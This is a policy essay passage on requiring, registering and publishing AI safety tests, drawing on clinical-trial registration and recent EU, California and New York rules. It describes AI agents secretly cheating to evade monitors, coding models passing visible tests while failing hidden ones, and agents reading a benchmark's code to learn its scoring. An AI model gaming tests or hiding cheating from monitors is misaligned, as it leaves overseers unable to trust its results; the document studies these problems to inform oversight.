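Embedded assessors also mostly produce reports, and outsiders can't rerun the tests behind them. Their work would help the field more if they ran the same test at different companies. METR is close to being able to do this for monitoring systems. It has attacked Anthropic's monitors, has run a similar exercise at OpenAI, and has a preliminary agreement with OpenAI for another. If it used the same set of attacks at both companies and published the share that each company's monitors caught, outsiders could for the first time compare two safety methods that they can't test themselves. Either company could still refuse, and a company that expected to do worse would have more reason to refuse.

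## Requiring tests and the publication of their results

A law could take away a company's right to refuse a test. But "mandatory testing" can mean four different duties, and each one addresses a different failure:

- A duty to test stops developers from avoiding bad news by not looking for it.
- A duty to register a test means telling a public registry what the test will measure before running it. This stops developers from running several tests and then presenting the most flattering one as the plan all along.
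- A duty to publish stops them from keeping bad results to themselves.
- A duty to let others test helps when a developer has picked an easy test or misreported a hard one.

One duty without the others can achieve little or even backfire. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a duty to publish test results discourages firms from testing unless the law also requires them to test.

Registration, which requires a developer to name its test in advance, is the least familiar of the four in AI. Suppose a safeguard doesn't work but has a 20% chance of passing any one test by luck. A developer that tries five tests has a 67% chance of at least one pass, and can truthfully publish only that result. If it had to register a single test, the chance would stay at 20%.

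### What happened when heart trials had to register

American drug law already requires researchers to register certain trials within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and, separately, to report summary results within a year of the trial's main completion date, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*.

The most striking evidence for registration comes from heart medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large drug and supplement trials funded by America's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publishing them, and none of the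 earlier ones.

Registration could explain the drop because it made researchers name their main outcome. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the researchers had been free to choose that measure as their main outcome, at least 48% of the later trials could have reported success, which is close to the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin also considered other explanations. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add anything, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. The later trials didn't face tougher comparisons, since about 60% of both the earlier and later trials used a placebo. Drug companies also stayed involved, contributing money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials.

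The type of outcome measured also changed, but that doesn't explain the drop in successes. Ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, while most later trials counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events. But even among trials that measured illness or death directly, successes fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

A bigger problem is that 18 of the 25 later trials started before the registry opened in 2000, so researchers must have registered many of them partway through. Registration may have stopped researchers from switching outcomes at the end of those trials, but it can't have shaped their original plans. Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the change.

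Other studies differ on how much registration matters. Among 425 trials in *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration*, 89% of unregistered trials reported favourable findings, compared with 64% of registered ones. But *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely to favour the drug as unregistered ones. Registration probably reduces selective reporting, but the fall from 57% to 8% is a poor measure of how much.

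### Registered trials with missing results

A 2007 American law required companies to register many clinical trials and report their results. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examined trials behind approved psychiatric and neurological drugs. Only 10% of the trials from before the law applied had results in the public registry, compared with all of the later ones. Of the 29 earlier trials without a positive result, companies and researchers left 10 unpublished and published 7 with a misleading interpretation. They published all six of the later trials without a positive result, one of them with a misleading interpretation.

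These companies had a strong reason to comply because they wanted the regulator's approval. Compliance is worse across medicine. The FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6% of the studies that very probably had to report them, and in March it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers.

*Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* puts the maximum fine for failing to report trial results at $14,724 per study per day, or about $5.4 million a year. But the FDA hadn't fined anyone for this in five years, as Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*. The agency's commissioner accused companies of suppressing bad results, but two lawyers told Al-Faruque that many researchers don't know about the duty to report or forget the deadline.

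Even published results need checking. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) compared late-stage trials in leading journals with their registry entries and found at least one discrepancy in the results of 74% of them. Any AI registry would therefore need staff to chase missing results and compare published ones with the original plan.

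### What a registered AI safety test would state

The entry below is invented. It describes a test of a monitor, a safety method that checks an AI coding agent's work for sabotage.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Versions | The exact agent and monitor, with all settings |
| Tasks | 1,000 coding tasks, in half of which the agent has instructions to sabotage the code |
| Baselines | A keyword search and a cheap general-purpose model, each tuned with as much effort as the monitor |
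| Attempts | One run of the final monitor, plus the number of earlier versions tried on similar tasks |
| Failure | The monitor catches less than 80% of sabotage with 1% false alarms, or beats the cheap model by less than 5 percentage points |
| Publication | Within 60 days, whatever the result, with an explanation if the developer abandons the test |

The developer could keep the tasks secret and publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the task file that would change if anyone edited a question. Outsiders could later use the hash to check that the tasks were the original ones. The final write-up could be modeled on STREAM, the checklist for reporting biological and chemical tests.

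A registry would also show outsiders which tests developers started but never published.

Developers could get around a registration requirement because AI tests are quick to run. A drug company can't secretly run a trial on thousands of patients before registering it, but a developer can run 1,000 coding tasks in an afternoon and register the test only if it likes the score. To prevent this, an outside evaluator could write or choose the tasks after the developer has registered its monitor and its definition of failure.

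Developers also run far too many small tests to register them all. It would make more sense to register only the tests a developer plans to use as evidence that a model is safe to release or that a safety product works. Researchers could still publish results from unregistered tests, as long as they labelled them exploratory.

### The rules in December 2026

No rule in the table requires developers to register individual tests.

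| Rule | Status | Test | Publish results | Let others test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, through its code of practice | The Act is law; the code is voluntary | Yes, before release | In full to the regulator, with a public summary where necessary | Yes, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | Law | Yes, under the developer's own published framework | Public summary | No, but developers must disclose how far outsiders were involved |
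| New York's RAISE Act | Law, in effect from 1 January 2027 | Under the developer's own framework | Developers must publish the framework | No duty reported |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal safety teams | No duty reported | Outside auditors by 31 December |
| Three main proposals in Congress | Proposed | Yes, through a new federal regulator | Varies | Government evaluators, in one proposal |

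The European rules go furthest. Developers of the most capable models must meet the AI Act's safety duties but can choose how. Following the Code of Practice is one accepted way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) addresses several gaps in developers' reports. Developers must compare a model's risks with and without safeguards, a comparison Bowen and colleagues had found missing from most of the documents they examined. They must send the regulator all the relevant results, along with at least five randomly chosen examples from each test. They must also test their safety methods, which is the kind of test that is otherwise scarcest, as thoroughly as their case for releasing the model requires, including against deliberate attacks.

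The code also contains something close to registration. Before release, a developer must set measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and explain which risks it would accept. Committing to a threshold makes a bad result harder to excuse, though the developer still chooses the threshold and the tests.

The public sees much less, because developers need to publish only a summary, and only if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. They must also use outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one or they looked early for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any.

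Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so it will probably have to rely heavily on what developers send it.

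California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires less testing but more public disclosure. It applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. With each new model, these developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. They may redact trade secrets and dangerous details, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

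The law doesn't require models to reach any particular score. If a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, the developer must report it to the state, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke deception. This exception gives developers less reason to avoid such tests. An earlier version of the bill, described in a California State Assembly analysis, would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement.

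New York requires large developers to register themselves, rather than their tests, by 1 January 2027. They must also publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The state's attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

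The White House accord is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should check.

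Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three main proposals in Congress. All three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

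These rules mostly cover large developers and their models. They don't require a startup that sells only a content filter or a lie detector to test its product. Because the laws use computing power to decide which models pose the greatest risk, they also leave out many models that anyone can download. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 500 popular open models and found safety fields in the documentation of about 75%. But these often contained only a general warning, without explaining how anyone had tested the model.

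### Protecting outside researchers

An easier way to get more outside tests is to stop punishing the people who run them. A safe harbour is a promise not to take action against researchers who follow certain rules.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues argued that developers' terms of service deter independent safety research. To find out whether a model will help with a crime, a researcher usually has to ask it to, and the developer may then suspend the researcher's account or threaten to sue. Longpre and colleagues proposed a legal safe harbour against lawsuits and a technical one against suspensions, for researchers who act in good faith and report flaws responsibly.

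Longpre and colleagues extended the idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They proposed standard flaw reports, company programmes that accept reports of other flaws as well as security bugs, and a way to share reports between developers, since a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others.

Companies have adopted parts of this. OpenAI widened its safe harbour to include some research on model safety after seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal. The EU code goes further. Developers who sign it promise to give outside evaluators free access to their most capable released models, and to versions with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate, in court or by technical means, against evaluators who publish their findings. Developers can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while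 Meta refused.

But developers choose which evaluators get this access, using criteria they publish themselves. Researchers they turn down may have no clear protection. The code also covers only models, so it wouldn't help a customer whose contract forbids publishing a test of a startup's content filter.

### When penalties reward hiding

The most serious objection to penalising bad results is that it may teach people to hide them. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) makes this argument about AI models that developers punish during training. Government fines for companies are different, but they raise a similar problem.

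In Hochberg's model, an AI agent earns a reward of 1 for appearing to complete a task. It can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat secretly or report that the task is impossible. A monitor catches some cheating, and the developer withholds the reward when it does. Secret cheating becomes more attractive than open cheating if:

d_O − d_K > c

Here d_O is the chance that the monitor catches open cheating, d_K is the chance that it catches secret cheating, and *c* is what the cheater gives up to keep the cheating secret.

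Suppose the monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 30% of secret cheating. Cheating costs the agent 0.05 in effort and hiding it costs another 0.05. With these invented figures, the agent can expect the following from a task it knows to be impossible:

| Agent's choice | No penalty | No reward if caught | No reward for any cheating | No reward if caught, but 0.8 for an honest report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
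| Cheat openly | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Cheat secretly | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.60 |
| Give up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Report that the task is impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

A penalty makes the agent cheat secretly instead of openly, so the developer sees fewer violations and may think the problem is solved. The monitor would have to catch more than 90% of the secret cheating before the agent would do better by giving up.

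Adding a fine to the lost reward may not solve this. In the example, the fine would have to be more than twice the reward if the monitor never flagged honest work. If it wrongly flagged 20% of honest work, the fine would have to be more than six times the reward. At 30%, no fine would be enough, because the agent would be just as likely to be fined for honest work as for secret cheating.

The penalty is effective on tasks that the agent is confident it can solve. If honest work takes 0.2 units of effort, the agent works honestly whenever it puts the chance that the task is impossible below 25%.

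Hochberg prefers to fix the flaw that rewards cheating, so that even undetected cheating gains nothing. If that isn't possible, the developer can reward honest reports and check some of them to prevent false ones. In the example, a developer that gives a reward of 0.8 for each report and checks a third of the reports removes the advantage of secret cheating at every level of confidence. In practice, the developer would have trouble choosing the right share of reports to check, because it doesn't know how much secret cheating it misses.

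Hochberg also proposes a second monitor that the developer never uses in training. Suppose the agent secretly cheats on 20% of tasks, and the first monitor catches 30% of that cheating while the second catches 80%. The first monitor then flags 6% of all tasks and the second flags 16%. If the developer had eliminated cheating, neither would flag any. The comparison fails if the agent has learned to fool both monitors.

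The data in the paper don't show that penalties make concealment more common. Hochberg reanalysed 266 published training runs in which coding models lost reward when a probe detected signs of deception. Some models passed the tests they could see but failed many hidden ones. Differences of more than 30 percentage points between the two pass rates became rarer as the penalty rose:

| Size of penalty | Runs with a large difference |
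|---|---|
| None | 21 of 29 |
| 1 | 46 of 86 |
| 3 | 31 of 90 |
| 10 | 13 of 90 |

But low probe scores were a poor sign of good behaviour. Of the 119 penalised runs with low scores, 75 still had a difference of more than 10 percentage points. A second check, which ran the same probe on an unmodified copy of the original model, left 67 runs, and 33 of those still had a difference that large. So a penalty can help, but the developer needs to look at the model's work to find out whether it did.

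A law that fines developers for low scores but relies on their own reports would create a similar danger among companies. A developer could avoid the fine by choosing an easier test or by not recording a bad result. Hochberg's remedies suggest a better design, in which regulators could impose smaller penalties for faults that developers report themselves, recheck a random sample of reports, and let outsiders repeat important tests so that developers gain less by hiding results.

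Companies have more to lose from concealment than Hochberg's agent does. Employees can expose it, and California bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Penalising a lie more heavily than a bad score gives a developer a reason to tell the truth, if someone has a good chance of catching the lie.

Hochberg wants developers to report incidents, near misses and fixes to an independent body, and to state whether an independent monitor confirmed that each fix worked. No existing body has both the access and the authority to collect such reports from every developer, so a reporting requirement would probably need new legislation.

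### Weak tests and dangerous details

A law that names a particular benchmark could soon be out of date, and developers would train their models to do well on it in the meantime. The EU code avoids this by requiring "state-of-the-art" evaluations without listing them. But a developer and a regulator may disagree about what "state-of-the-art" means, and the developer knows far more about its own model.

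A developer could still benefit from a weak test under the code, because the code exempts models similar to earlier ones. To qualify, a new model must score no higher than the earlier one on suitable short benchmarks of dangerous abilities, so the developer has a reason to prefer a benchmark that fails to detect an improvement. The code reduces this risk by also requiring that the developer know of no other difference that could make the new model materially more dangerous.

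Full publication can also help people build weapons or get around safeguards, and AI models can exploit it too. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents read the benchmark's paper and code to work out how it would score them.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers publish general summaries and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. For example, a developer might publish how it tested a monitor and how the monitor did on misalignment tests, but not the exact attacks that got through. The paper points out that neither California's law nor the EU code specifies which information about internally used models should become public.

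This arrangement keeps dangerous details secret, but it also makes it easy for developers to withhold embarrassing ones. A regulator could limit this abuse by requiring developers to publish the overall score even when the tasks stay secret. A customer would want to know that a monitor caught 60% of sabotage attempts, and publishing that figure probably wouldn't help a terrorist.
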